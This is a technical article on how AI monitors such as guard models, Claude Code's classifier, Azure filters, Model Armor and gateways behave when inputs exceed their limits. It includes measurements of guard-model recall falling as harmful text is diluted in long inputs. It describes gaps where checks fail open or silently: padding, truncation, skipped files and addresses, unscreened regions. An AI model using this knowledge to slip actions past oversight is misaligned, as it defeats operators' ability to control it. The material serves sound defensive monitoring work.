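# Fail-Open and Fail-Closed Defaults for AI Monitors at Their Capacity Limits

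## What a monitor's limits are and how it can respond to them

An AI monitor is a model, a program or a person that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system for harm. Chatbot companies use monitors to screen messages. Makers of coding agents (AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer) use monitors to decide which commands may run. Many monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Every monitor has a capacity limit, which is the most text it can process, or the most time, computation or human review it can use, on one input or in a given period. Whoever installs a monitor has to decide what happens to an over-limit input, which is one that the monitor cannot fully check within that limit.

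Suppose a coding agent has worked on a large program for several hours. Before each risky command, a second model reads the record of the session and approves or refuses the command. The record grows with every file the agent opens, and eventually it no longer fits in the second model's context window. If the agent then tries to delete a directory, the second model can't check the command, and the developer must have decided what happens next. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code has a check of this kind, chose to ask the user, and to block the command if no user is available.

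Language models process text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and the record stops fitting when it exceeds that limit.

The approving model in this example is a blocking monitor, meaning the command waits for its verdict. An offline monitor reviews records after the action has taken place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a model that graded past sessions from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a third option, in which a check runs in parallel with the main model. This saves time, but some work has already happened when the verdict arrives, so the guide recommends blocking checks where starting the main model would cost too much or be too risky. When an offline monitor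 runs out of capacity, records go unread. That matters, but the monitor could not have stopped those actions anyway, so the choice between letting actions through and stopping them mostly concerns blocking monitors.

Two rates describe how well a monitor does on what it checks. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the approving model missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, a recall of 83%, and flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. With only 52 cases, chance could move the recall figure by about ten points either way. Raising recall usually raises the false positive rate too. A quicker first stage, which passes suspicious actions on for closer reading, missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but flagged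 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

### Four kinds of limit

In the example above, the limit is length. Anthropic offers Claude Code sessions with a window of 200,000 or 1 million tokens, and a session that filled the larger window would be five times as long as a monitor with the smaller window could fit. Even a monitor with the same size window as the agent has less room than the agent, because the monitor's own instructions take up part of the window.

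Time per check is a separate limit, and it can matter even when inputs are short. *The Agent Knew* (2026) timed a monitor that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. One call took 33 seconds, while the agents under review took between 5.8 and 30 seconds per turn. The slowest tenth of calls took 55 seconds or more, so an operator who set a 55-second deadline would need a way to handle the roughly one check in ten that missed it.

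The total computation available limits how many checks an operator can run. In the same experiment, the monitor used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's own turn, and 41 to 64 times as much where the agent was a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. These figures are for the best case, in which the monitor reuses earlier work on the same text. Running 24 checks together reduced each check's share of processor time to 3.2 seconds, but a user waiting for one verdict may wait as long as before. An operator without enough computation to check everything has to lower coverage, the share of inputs or actions that a monitor checks at all.

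Human review is usually the scarcest of the four. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but OpenAI sent them to a reviewer model instead, which refused 7. Coverage was therefore 7.2% by design. Even that was more than OpenAI wanted its staff to review, partly because people who tire of too many requests approve commands without understanding them.

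Easing one limit tends to add load on another. Chunking, which means splitting an input into pieces and checking each one separately, lets a monitor handle inputs longer than its context window but requires more calls. Handing hard cases to people saves computation but takes up their attention.

### Fail-open, fail-closed and the responses between them

A fail-open system lets an input or action proceed when the monitor cannot complete its check, while a fail-closed system stops it. The choice between them predates AI. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, lists failing open as a design flaw and gives an example involving a capacity limit. A network switch keeps a table of which machine is on which connection so that it can send each message only to its destination. When the table overflows, some switches send all traffic to every connection,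 which keeps messages arriving but lets an eavesdropper read them. MITRE attributes most such designs to a wish to keep the product working and keep support costs down.

The two rates show what each default does. Let *r* be the monitor's recall and *f* its false positive rate on inputs within the limit. Let *q* be the share of harmful inputs that are over the limit, and *p* the share of harmless ones. Then, for the system as a whole:

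| Default | Share of harmful inputs stopped | Share of harmless inputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | (1 − *q*)*r* | (1 − *p*)*f* |
| Fail-closed | (1 − *q*)*r* + *q* | (1 − *p*)*f* + *p* |

By Anthropic's figures, a monitor stops 83% of harmful inputs and 0.4% of harmless ones. If 1% of each kind are too long for the monitor, failing open stops 82.2% of harmful inputs and failing closed stops 83.2%, but failing closed also raises the share of harmless inputs stopped from 0.4% to 1.4%. The difference in harmful inputs stopped is this small only if they are no more likely than harmless ones to be too long, and people who intend harm can choose what they send. If half of the harmful inputs were over the limit, a fail-open system would stop 41.5% of them and a fail-closed system would stop 91.5%.

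Many systems put something softer in front of either default. A fallback is what the system does in place of the normal check, and there are roughly five kinds:

- Hold the action and try the check again. This helps when the cause is temporary, such as an overloaded server. It does nothing for a session that is too long, which will be just as long on the next attempt unless something shortens it.
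- Check part of the input, for instance the latest messages or a sample. The verdict then covers only the part that the monitor read.
- Use another monitor, perhaps one with a larger window and a higher price, or a cheaper and cruder one that at least finishes.
- Ask a person. In OpenAI's toolkit the program can store the paused run and resume it when an answer comes, so the person need not be there at the time.
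- Allow only low-risk actions until the check works again. Anthropic advises Claude Code users whose monitor stays unavailable to carry on with tasks that only read files and to come back to the blocked action later. Somebody must have drawn up the list of low-risk actions beforehand, since the monitor is in no position to do it.

All five fallbacks can also fail. Retries end, the second monitor has its own limited context window, and the person may be asleep. A fallback therefore postpones the choice between open and closed, which is often useful, but a designer who specifies only the fallback hasn't decided what happens when it fails. OpenAI does specify this for agents that do authorised security work, where its advice is to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable".

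### Which default is the safe one

The standard argument for failing closed comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which the paper credits to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Nobody has access until the system finds a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue mainly that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person soon complains, whereas one that works by exclusion tends to let the wrong person in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They also argue that the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some of the objects in it, and that it is safer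 to refuse access to those by default.

This reasoning applies well to over-limit inputs, which are the sort of case designers overlook. The part about complaints applies less fully. A developer at the keyboard notices at once when a command doesn't run, but if an agent working overnight skips a blocked command and continues with the rest, the refusal may appear only in a log.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered allowing actions and keeping a reliable record of them, which is roughly what a fail-open system with an offline monitor does. They doubted this approach because, after a break-in, it is hard to guarantee that the record survives and that anyone discovers the breach. Practice has since changed, and Smith (2012), reviewing the principles, calls logging an essential feature of every secure system. Logging is therefore sensible alongside a blocking monitor, but the 1975 doubt about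 using records in place of one remains.

Whether refusal is the safe state depends on the hazard. When a building with electric locks loses power, the fire exit should unlock because there may be people behind it, but the vault should stay locked to prevent theft. Lock makers call the first lock "fail-safe" and the second "fail-secure", while many computer security engineers take "fail-safe default" to mean refusal. Two engineers could therefore agree that a monitor should be fail-safe and build opposite things. "Fail-open" and "fail-closed" avoid this confusion because they describe only what the system does.

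A single door can need both defaults. Smith illustrates the 1975 principle with a shop's emergency exit, which stays locked to people outside but opens for people inside in an emergency. Smith considers "deny by default" a narrower version of the principle, focused on access control, and reads the original wording as applying to safety and control systems as well.

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that refusing access is safe only if people use the system to get information, an assumption the 1975 paper never states. Someone who is refused information is no worse off than before. But when software controls physical things, refusal can leave a person unable to correct a machine that is going wrong. Massacci's gravest example is the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which the pilots could not take back control from software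 that was acting on faulty sensor readings. A milder example comes from Lappeenranta in Finland, where an attack cut a heating system off from its network. The heaters in effect used "hold and retry" with no step to take if retrying failed, so they rebooted repeatedly to restore the connection and eventually stopped heating.

Agents that run commands are more like Massacci's machines than like a filing system. Blocking a chatbot from opening a document leaves everything as it was, but blocking the second half of a database transfer, or a command that would shut down a runaway process, may itself cause damage. This is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" and that a design which departs from one needs careful review. A fail-open monitor would need a specific reason to let an action through, such as the damage that blocking it could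 do.

### Checks that fail without an error

Every default and fallback above starts from a visible signal that the check did not finish: a timeout, an error about length, or a reply that the software cannot interpret. A well-built system separates these failures from refusals. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer model in Codex, says that Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, so if timeouts counted as refusals, a slow reviewer could end a harmless session.

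A monitor can also keep returning verdicts past the point where it works well. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports both problems in guard models given long inputs: some models replied in the wrong format, and harmful texts were increasingly labeled "safe". The mislabeling came mainly from dilution, in which surrounding harmless text reduces the harmful share of an input.

Human reviewers have the same weakness. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and put one plainly dangerous command among the approval requests that each of them saw. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so the exact rates warrant some caution.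 Those caveats do less to explain the decline within a session. The decline matters when a monitor's fallback is to ask a person, because the sessions that exceed a monitor's capacity are the long ones. A person might be more alert than these testers if an automated check had handled the earlier requests, but the study did not test that.

A default triggered by errors applies only when the monitor fails visibly. If the surrounding program receives no verdict, it applies the default. If it receives a verdict of "safe", it lets the action go ahead, even when the input is so long that the monitor has become unreliable. A monitor set to fail closed can therefore stop every input that causes an error and still let harmful long inputs through. Software that cuts an over-long input to fit the window without recording the cut makes this worse, because the monitor then returns an ordinary-looking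 verdict on part of the text instead of a visible error. For the default to cover unreliable verdicts too, the operator has to set the capacity limit at the length where recall becomes unacceptable, which may be far below the length at which the monitor first returns an error.

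## Listing the limits of an AI monitor and what happens at each

Before choosing defaults, an operator needs a list of each monitor's limits, what the software does at each limit, and who finds out. The list works best with one row per limit instead of one per product, because the same product often treats an overloaded monitor differently from an overlong input. Each row should say exactly who finds out, because an agent may receive an error message that its user never sees, and sometimes the only notice is a field in a reply, which helps only if a program reads it. Each row should also carry a date, since suppliers change both limits and defaults. The list should include what never reaches the monitor, because an input that skips the check produces no error.

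### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier approves or refuses actions in place of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, and has since extended that default to interactive terminal sessions on nearly all accounts.

Many actions skip the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow, refuse or ask about particular commands. It then approves read-only actions and edits to files in the project's directory. Anthropic reasons that reading changes nothing and that developers can review edits in their version history. Almost everything else, mostly shell commands and network operations, goes to the classifier. A rule allowing all shell commands would keep them from reaching the classifier, so Claude Code suspends such broad rules while auto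 mode is on. In an option called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes many tool calls. Anthropic notes that the classifier reads that program once, before it runs, and does not review the calls inside it.

Actions that skip the classifier keep working when it fails. Other actions need its verdict, so Claude Code does not run them if the classifier is overloaded, slow or unreachable. It gives the agent a message that names the cause where it can, such as a timeout or a rate limit, and the agent usually tries again. Most of these failures pass quickly, but Anthropic warns that on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the classifier also appears as "temporarily unavailable" when the customer's account lacks permission to use it. In that case, every retry fails until somebody grants the permission.

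Claude Code also blocks the action when it cannot interpret the classifier's verdict, but a retry usually works. A retry fails when a separate safety filter on Anthropic's servers has refused the classifier's request over something earlier in the conversation, because the retry sends the same conversation to the same filter. In that case, Claude Code blocks the action but tells the agent that the block does not mean the action was judged unsafe, and that it should move on to other tasks. Before version 2.1.225, the agent got the same message as for a real refusal, and the failure counted toward the thresholds at which auto mode pauses and asks the user (three blocks in a row or twenty in a session).

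Retrying also fails when the conversation has outgrown the classifier's context window. The classifier's copy of the conversation includes the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's own prose or the contents of files and web pages. Unlike the simplified monitor's copy in the opening example, it does not grow with every file the agent opens, but it still grows with every command. Anthropic's *Error reference* explained in May 2026 that a retry cannot succeed because "the transcript only grows". Claude Code now tries to compact the conversation instead, by replacing older messages with a summary.

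Compacting the conversation can weaken the check. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block any command that would upload code. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when compacting removes the message that contained it. The classifier then keeps returning verdicts without that boundary, and because no check has failed, no default applies. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a rule instead, because rules do not depend on the conversation.

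If compacting fails, an interactive session asks the user, as in the opening example. In May 2026, Claude Code aborted an unattended run at this point, but by November Anthropic had changed it to block the action and continue the rest of the run. Repeated refusals also used to end an unattended run and no longer do. The newer behavior is still fail-closed for each action, and it preserves work that does not need the check. However, the failure is easier to overlook than an aborted run, because a run that skipped its last ten commands may appear to finish normally, and somebody has to look through the output to notice.

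The response also depends on where the classifier runs. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a guide on a personal website, the classifier moved to Anthropic's servers in version 2.1.278, on September 19, 2026. Anthropic describes a more gradual change, in which sessions that go through a cloud provider request server review by default from that version on, while Anthropic is still introducing the change for direct connections. If the server does not review a session at all, Claude Code goes back to sending its own requests to the classifier.

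If the server does review the session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. This includes cases where the conversation is too long, so the user keeps getting denials instead of questions until the conversation is shorter. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code stops the turn, which ends an unattended run with an error. An entry reading "conversation too long: asks the user" would therefore be correct for only some Claude Code sessions, and the operator has to find out which kind is in use.

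Users get less notice of a failed check than of a refusal. When the classifier refuses an action, Claude Code shows a notification and adds the action to a list of recently blocked actions, where the user can approve it. When the classifier's reply is unreadable, or the safety filter refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code does neither. An interactive session shows a dim line saying that the action did not run, whereas versions before 2.1.296 showed a red error. The quieter notice is defensible because the action was stopped and most such failures are brief, but anyone who relies on the list of blocked actions will not see the actions stopped by a failed check.

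One check in auto mode fails open. The agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and reports back, and the classifier reviews the subagent's work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The risk is limited because this review only adds a warning even when the classifier finds a problem, and the subagent's individual actions have already been through the normal checks.

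### Filters that model providers host

Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service through which companies use OpenAI's models, does the opposite. It runs prompts and replies through models that check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The reply carries status code 200, the standard web code for success, and the only sign of the failure is an error object in the `content_filter_results` field with the message "The contents are not filtered". A prompt that the filter blocks gets code 400, an error. A program that checks only status codes will therefore detect blocked prompts but not unfiltered requests, so Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object.

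Even that advice may not be enough. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a January 2024 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked why the text had come back empty and included what appears to be one of these replies. The error was in the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s", and the field that Microsoft tells developers to check was empty. One reply from 2024 is weak evidence about the service today, but it is a reason to test whether the notice appears in the documented field.

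Azure AI Content Safety is a separate service that developers call from their own programs. Microsoft's *Text Operations* lists a maximum of 10,000 characters per request. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* states that the service throttles free-tier customers once they reach their limit on calls. When a stand-alone service like this one returns an error or no response, the developer's program determines what happens to the input. LiteLLM, an open-source program that forwards requests to many AI models, splits text that exceeds the length limit between words and sends each piece separately. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* states that LiteLLM blocks the whole request if Azure flags any piece.

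A monitor's real limit may be lower than the documented one. *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (J C, 2025) describes a test of a preview version of another Azure check, which tests whether an answer is supported by its sources. Above 7,500 characters, the service returned a length error, as documented. From 751 to 7,500 characters, it returned a wrong result and no error. A developer who relied on the length error to find the limit would have overestimated it by a factor of ten. This is one user's report about one feature, and Microsoft may have fixed the problem.

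Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and replies, gives a clearer signal when text is too long. Most of its filters have a limit of 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. A filter that finds something normally returns `MATCH_FOUND`, whatever the length of the text. A filter that finds nothing returns `NO_MATCH_FOUND` if the text is within the limit and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, with the reason, if it is longer. A fail-closed program needs this distinction between finding nothing and not reading everything. But a program that blocks only on `MATCH_FOUND` still fails open on long inputs, whether or not its author intended that.

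`EXECUTION_SKIPPED` can also hide a match. Operators can write exclusion rules that make Model Armor disregard certain matches, but Model Armor applies these rules only to roughly the first 130,000 tokens. If a filter finds a match in a longer input and no rule excludes it within that first part, the filter returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, because a rule might have excluded the match if applied to the rest of the input. Treating this result as a pass would let through text in which a filter had found a match.

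Model Armor reports some of its other limits less clearly. It skips files over 4 MB, and it scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text. Google Cloud documents no special result for the remaining addresses, so a clean result for a text with 300 addresses covers only the first 256.

These figures have changed quickly. In June 2025 Google Cloud warned that detection became less accurate beyond the token limit "but no error is returned". By August 2026 Model Armor reported skipped checks, and Google Cloud gave the limit for most filters as 10,000 tokens. Three months later that limit was more than six times as high. An operator still using the August figure would be blocking or splitting a lot of text that Model Armor could now process whole.

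When Model Armor fails, the outcome depends on the product that called it. Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, through which developers use Google's Gemini models, skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, returns an error or is not available in that region. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says this can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". That is accurate for a brief outage, but in a region without Model Armor every request would go unscreened. The platform still reports permission and quota problems when the operator has set Model Armor to block.

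The Gemini Enterprise app, which companies give to their staff, by contrast fails closed by default. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* specifies that the app rejects a request if Model Armor cannot process it, unless an administrator chooses to fail open. However, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, Model Armor does not screen the app's conversations with custom agents that an organization has built for itself.

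### Gateways and defaults that nobody chose

A gateway is a program that sits between an organization's applications and the AI models they use, so that the organization can run its checks in one place. AISIX is a gateway from the company API7, with an open-source version. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* describes separate settings for requests the gateway could not check, replies it could not check, and streamed replies too long for it to hold back while it checks them (262,144 bytes by default). All three fail closed unless the operator changes them. The first two apply when an outside monitoring service, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or OpenAI Moderation, times out, throttles the gateway or rejects a call. A service that never answers cannot apply its own default, so the gateway's setting determines what happens to the request or reply.

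If an operator sets AISIX to let unchecked traffic through, AISIX normally records the reason in each request's usage record. It omits the reason for an overlong stream, on the grounds that the operator asked for that behavior. Uploaded files skip every check under any setting, and the only trace is an empty field where evidence of a check would normally appear.

Upgrading AISIX can change whether it fails open or closed, even if the operator changes no settings. The setting for requests was open by default until version 0.11.0, so an operator who had never touched it could go from fail-open to fail-closed by upgrading. The same setting once had no effect on checks for keywords and personal data, and operators may have left it at "open" for that reason. After an upgrade, the setting applies to those checks, and they stop refusing requests that the gateway cannot read.

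DefenseClaw, Cisco's tool for checking what coding agents do, has separate settings for an unreachable monitor and a malformed reply. Cisco's *Fail modes* explains that an unreachable monitor may only be restarting, and that stopping a developer's work over a restart is worse than a short gap in checking. A malformed reply probably means that something is misconfigured, which the operator should know about. This reasoning suggests failing open in the first case and closed in the second, which Cisco recommends for strict production systems with a single customer. By default, however, DefenseClaw fails open in both cases and shows a warning in the terminal. Cisco recommends failing closed in both cases only for regulated systems that serve several customers.

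Some DefenseClaw installations also contain an older setting, `fail_mode`, which defaults to "closed" but has no effect on these checks. Anyone auditing the configuration could see that line and wrongly conclude that the system fails closed.

A system can also fail open because of how its code handles errors, even if the developer never chose that behavior. Suppose a program calls a monitor and blocks any request the monitor flags. If the call crashes and the program catches the error, logs it and carries on, the request goes through because nothing has flagged it. The program should instead let a request through only if the monitor has approved it. This is the distinction Saltzer and Schroeder drew between exclusion and permission.

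The software company Mend makes this behavior the default in its library of checks. When a check crashes, the library marks the result as a failed execution but not as a violation, and the request can continue. Mend's *Error handling* lists an invalid model name and a missing software component among the causes. Either could disable a check on every request until somebody noticed. Mend calls this mode "fail-safe" and the stricter alternative "fail-secure", using both terms as lock makers do.

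Unfamiliar replies can do the same damage as crashes. Kong, another gateway maker, has a plugin that sends traffic to Model Armor and acts on the results. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* records that before version 3.14 the plugin silently ignored results from filter types it did not recognize. An operator who switched on a new Google filter could have thought it was protecting the system while the plugin discarded its results. The plugin now blocks these requests, so an unsupported filter stops legitimate traffic until the operator removes it, but the operator learns that there is a problem.

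Silent truncation occurs when a program cuts a text to fit the monitor without recording the cut. It can happen without a crash or an odd reply. The program would catch it by comparing the length of the original with the length sent to the monitor and treating any difference as an unfinished check. LiteLLM makes a similar comparison for attachments. Model Armor skips files over its 4 MB limit, but LiteLLM blocks a request with such an attachment and gives both sizes in the error message, unless the operator has set it to let these attachments pass.

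The defaults in this table apply before an operator changes any setting.

| System | Limit or failure | Default | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, own classifier requests | Classifier overloaded, slow or unreachable | Action does not run; agent usually retries | Message to the agent; dim line for the user |
| Claude Code, own classifier requests | Unreadable verdict | Action does not run | As above, with no entry among recently blocked actions |
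| Claude Code, own classifier requests | Conversation too long and compacting fails | Interactive: asks the user. Unattended: action does not run, run continues | Question to the user, or a skipped action in the run's output |
| Claude Code, server review | No verdict, including for length | Action denied; turn stops after ten responses in a row | Cause named where known; warning or error when the turn stops |
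| Claude Code, review of a subagent's report | Classifier unavailable | Report delivered | Note to verify the work |
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Filter down or too slow | Passes unfiltered | Error object inside a successful reply |
| Azure AI Content Safety, called through LiteLLM | Over 10,000 characters | Splits the text and checks each piece | Request blocked if Azure flags a piece |
| Model Armor | Over 65,536 tokens, most filters | Calling program decides | `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` with the reason, if no match |
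| Model Armor | Over 256 web addresses | Scans the first 256 | None documented |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Model Armor unreachable, failing or absent from the region | Passes unscreened | None documented |
| Gemini Enterprise app | Model Armor cannot process the request | Rejects the request | The rejection |
| Model Armor, called through LiteLLM | Attachment over 4 MB | Blocks the request | Error giving both sizes |
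| AISIX, including with Bedrock Guardrails or OpenAI Moderation | Monitoring service times out, throttles or rejects the call | Blocks | Error naming the failure |
| AISIX | Streamed reply over 262,144 bytes | Blocks | Error naming the failure; no bypass record if set to open |
| DefenseClaw | Monitor unreachable | Allows | Warning in the terminal |
| DefenseClaw | Malformed reply | Allows | Warning in the terminal and a log entry |
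| Mend's library | Check crashes | Continues | Failure marked in the result |

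## Measuring how much a monitor misses in long inputs

The table above lists points at which monitors visibly fail or stop reading, but a monitor's verdicts can become unreliable at much shorter lengths. Qwen3Guard-Gen is a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team with a context window of 32,768 tokens, according to vLLM's guide *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*. When Chen and colleagues placed harmful passages inside longer harmless texts, the model flagged 88% of the 256-word inputs but only 63% of the 16,384-word ones, which came to roughly 22,000 tokens, or two-thirds of the window. The model never returned an unreadable verdict, even on inputs twice as long.

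A monitor's usable limit is the longest input length at which it still catches an acceptable share of harmful inputs. Two models with the same context window can have very different usable limits, so an operator has to measure the limit for each monitor.

### Tests of 13 guard models

Chen and colleagues took short texts, already labeled "safe" or "unsafe", from 17 existing test sets. They padded each text with passages from English Wikipedia to reach one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. They placed the labeled text at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Half the inputs used random passages, and half used passages on a similar topic. This produced 30,400 inputs, 17,600 of them harmful. Some were prompts to an AI system and others were replies from one.

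A harmful sentence in the Wikipedia text would have made the labels wrong, so the researchers ran every passage through several guard models and discarded any that at least one model flagged. These filtering models came from the same list as the models under test, so some of the tested models had already passed the filler text. The test therefore probably understates how often these models raise false alarms on ordinary documents.

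Average recall fell from 76.04% at 256 words to 25.10% at 32,768 words. Averaging the same models' results gives 63.7% at 1,024 words and 44.9% at 4,096, so about three-fifths of the fall had happened by 4,096 words. The share of harmless inputs that the models correctly passed changed by only 1.3 points on average, and most models did not raise more false alarms on longer inputs.

These recall averages cover 13 models, although the published results have 15 rows. Two versions of Qwen3Guard, which can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", each have a strict row, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose row, which counts it as safe. The averages use only the strict rows. Including the loose rows would change the fall in recall only slightly, from 50.94 points to 50.12, but the setting matters a good deal to anyone using the model. At 256 words, Qwen3Guard-Gen caught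 87.9% of harmful inputs in the strict setting and 56.5% in the loose one.

On average, recall drops with every increase in length, a decline Chen and colleagues describe as monotonic, but not every model follows this pattern. Nvidia's NemotronGuardV2 caught 17.1% of harmful inputs at 4,096 words and 25.1% at 32,768. NemotronGuardV3 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 also recovered slightly at the greatest length, but none of the three returned to a useful level of recall.

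Some of the measured misses were replies that the software could not interpret, rather than "safe" verdicts. At the greatest length, four models gave such replies on 6.5% to 39.7% of inputs, and the researchers counted each one as a wrong answer. A product that fails closed on unreadable verdicts, such as the one Mozilla.ai documents in *qwen3 guard*, would stop more harmful inputs than the recall figures suggest.

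WildGuard gave more unreadable replies than any other model, and its recall at 32,768 words was 0.09%. Chen and colleagues attribute the models' growing errors on harmless inputs to unreadable replies. If unreadable replies explain all of WildGuard's errors on harmless inputs, the published totals imply that a fail-closed system would have stopped about 37% of the harmful inputs and 43% of the harmless ones, which is no better than blocking inputs at random.

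Part of the fall at the greatest lengths may come from inputs that exceeded the models' context windows. A text of 32,768 English words is around 44,000 tokens. Google DeepMind's ShieldGemma has a window of about 8,000 tokens, according to LLM Reference's *ShieldGemma 9B*, so inputs of 8,192 words or more exceeded it. Its recall was zero at 16,384 and 32,768 words. Only the 32,768-word inputs would have exceeded Qwen3Guard-Gen's window. The same is probably true of WildGuard, since *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) gives a window of 32,000 tokens for a version of its base model. Chen and colleagues mention using YaRN, a technique that extends a model's window, for PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, but not for these three models.

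Exceeding the window cannot explain most of the loss, though. ShieldGemma's recall had already dropped from 41% to 7% at 4,096 words, which fits in its window. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66.1% to 14.5%, even though its inputs never came near the 128,000-token window of Llama 3.1, the model it is built on.

Wikipedia is also unlike the text that surrounds harmful material in most real inputs, so the researchers repeated the test on six of the models with other filler. Between the shortest and longest inputs, recall fell by 41 points in chatbot conversations, 35 points in program code (from 83.7% to 49.0%) and 33 points in Chinese text. The code result is the most relevant to monitors of coding agents, but the harmful passages still came from general safety tests, and a dangerous shell command may be easier or harder to find. Recall was roughly 2 to 4 points higher with filler on the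 same topic as the harmful passage than with random filler, so tests with random filler may slightly underestimate recall.

### Why harmless text hides harmful text

Adding harmless text makes an input longer and also makes the harmful part a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs that were just as long but contained only repeated copies of the harmful text. As these inputs grew longer, average recall fell from 85.41% to 67.50%, a loss of 18 points compared with 51 in the main test. This suggests that diluting the harmful text causes most of the loss in the main test.

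Length still matters somewhat. The 18 points are about a third of the loss in the main test, and they include any effect of inputs that exceeded a model's context window. The control may also understate the effect of length, because a monitor that reads the same harmful passage a hundred times has a hundred chances to detect it instead of the single chance it has in the main test.

The researchers then looked inside six of the models to see how dilution changes a verdict. When a language model processes a token, it draws on the tokens before it, and numbers called attention weights set how much each one contributes. A guard model forms its verdict at the last token of its input, just before it writes "safe" or "unsafe", so the weights at that token show which text the verdict draws on. The weights must add up to 1. Suppose the harmful passage has a total weight of *h* before this scaling,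 and each of *n* harmless words has a weight of *b*. Leaving aside the model's own instructions, which also take a share, the harmful passage receives

*h* / (*h* + *nb*)

of the attention. This share shrinks as *n* grows, even if *b* is very small.

In the six models, the harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest inputs to the longest, which were 128 times as long. The passage therefore still received much more attention for its length than the filler did, but not enough to keep its share from falling.

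The loss of attention then affects the verdict. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each word it could write next. Its verdict depends on the margin between two of them:

margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

The monitor's verdict is "unsafe" when the margin is positive and "safe" when it is negative. As the researchers added more filler, the average margin on harmful inputs shrank in all six models, and in several of them the margins for many inputs fell below zero. When the researchers repeated the harmful text instead, the margins mostly stayed level or rose slightly. The margin can shrink for some time before the verdict changes, so an operator who can read the margins might see a monitor weakening while its recall still looks good.

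Across the 48 combinations of model and length, attention, margin and recall moved together even after the researchers allowed for length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. To test whether attention affects recall, the researchers also changed the attention directly. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and they chose the 5% that most consistently favored the harmful passage over the filler. Multiplying the attention these heads gave to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. The chosen heads therefore affect the verdict, but 6.4 points is a small part of the loss in recall, so other heads or causes must account for much of it.

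Hiding the filler had a larger effect. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, the researchers blocked the models from using anything except the harmful passage and their own instructions, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. The models could evidently recognize many of the passages they had missed. When the researchers hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of filler visible instead, the models still flagged 24.0% of the inputs. Some of the 47.8% may therefore have been false alarms on harmful inputs, which would mean the models detected even fewer harmful passages at these lengths than their recall suggests. Neither intervention is a remedy, because both require knowing where the harmful passage is.

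### Frontier models reading coding sessions

Guard models are mostly small, but larger general-purpose models also perform worse as inputs grow. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found this decline even on deliberately simple tasks.

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested three frontier models as monitors of coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Records of coding sessions often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests rarely used records above 100,000. One of the paper's two tests added an obviously malicious action to a real, harmless session. The other joined harmless sessions to a record of an agent subtly misbehaving.

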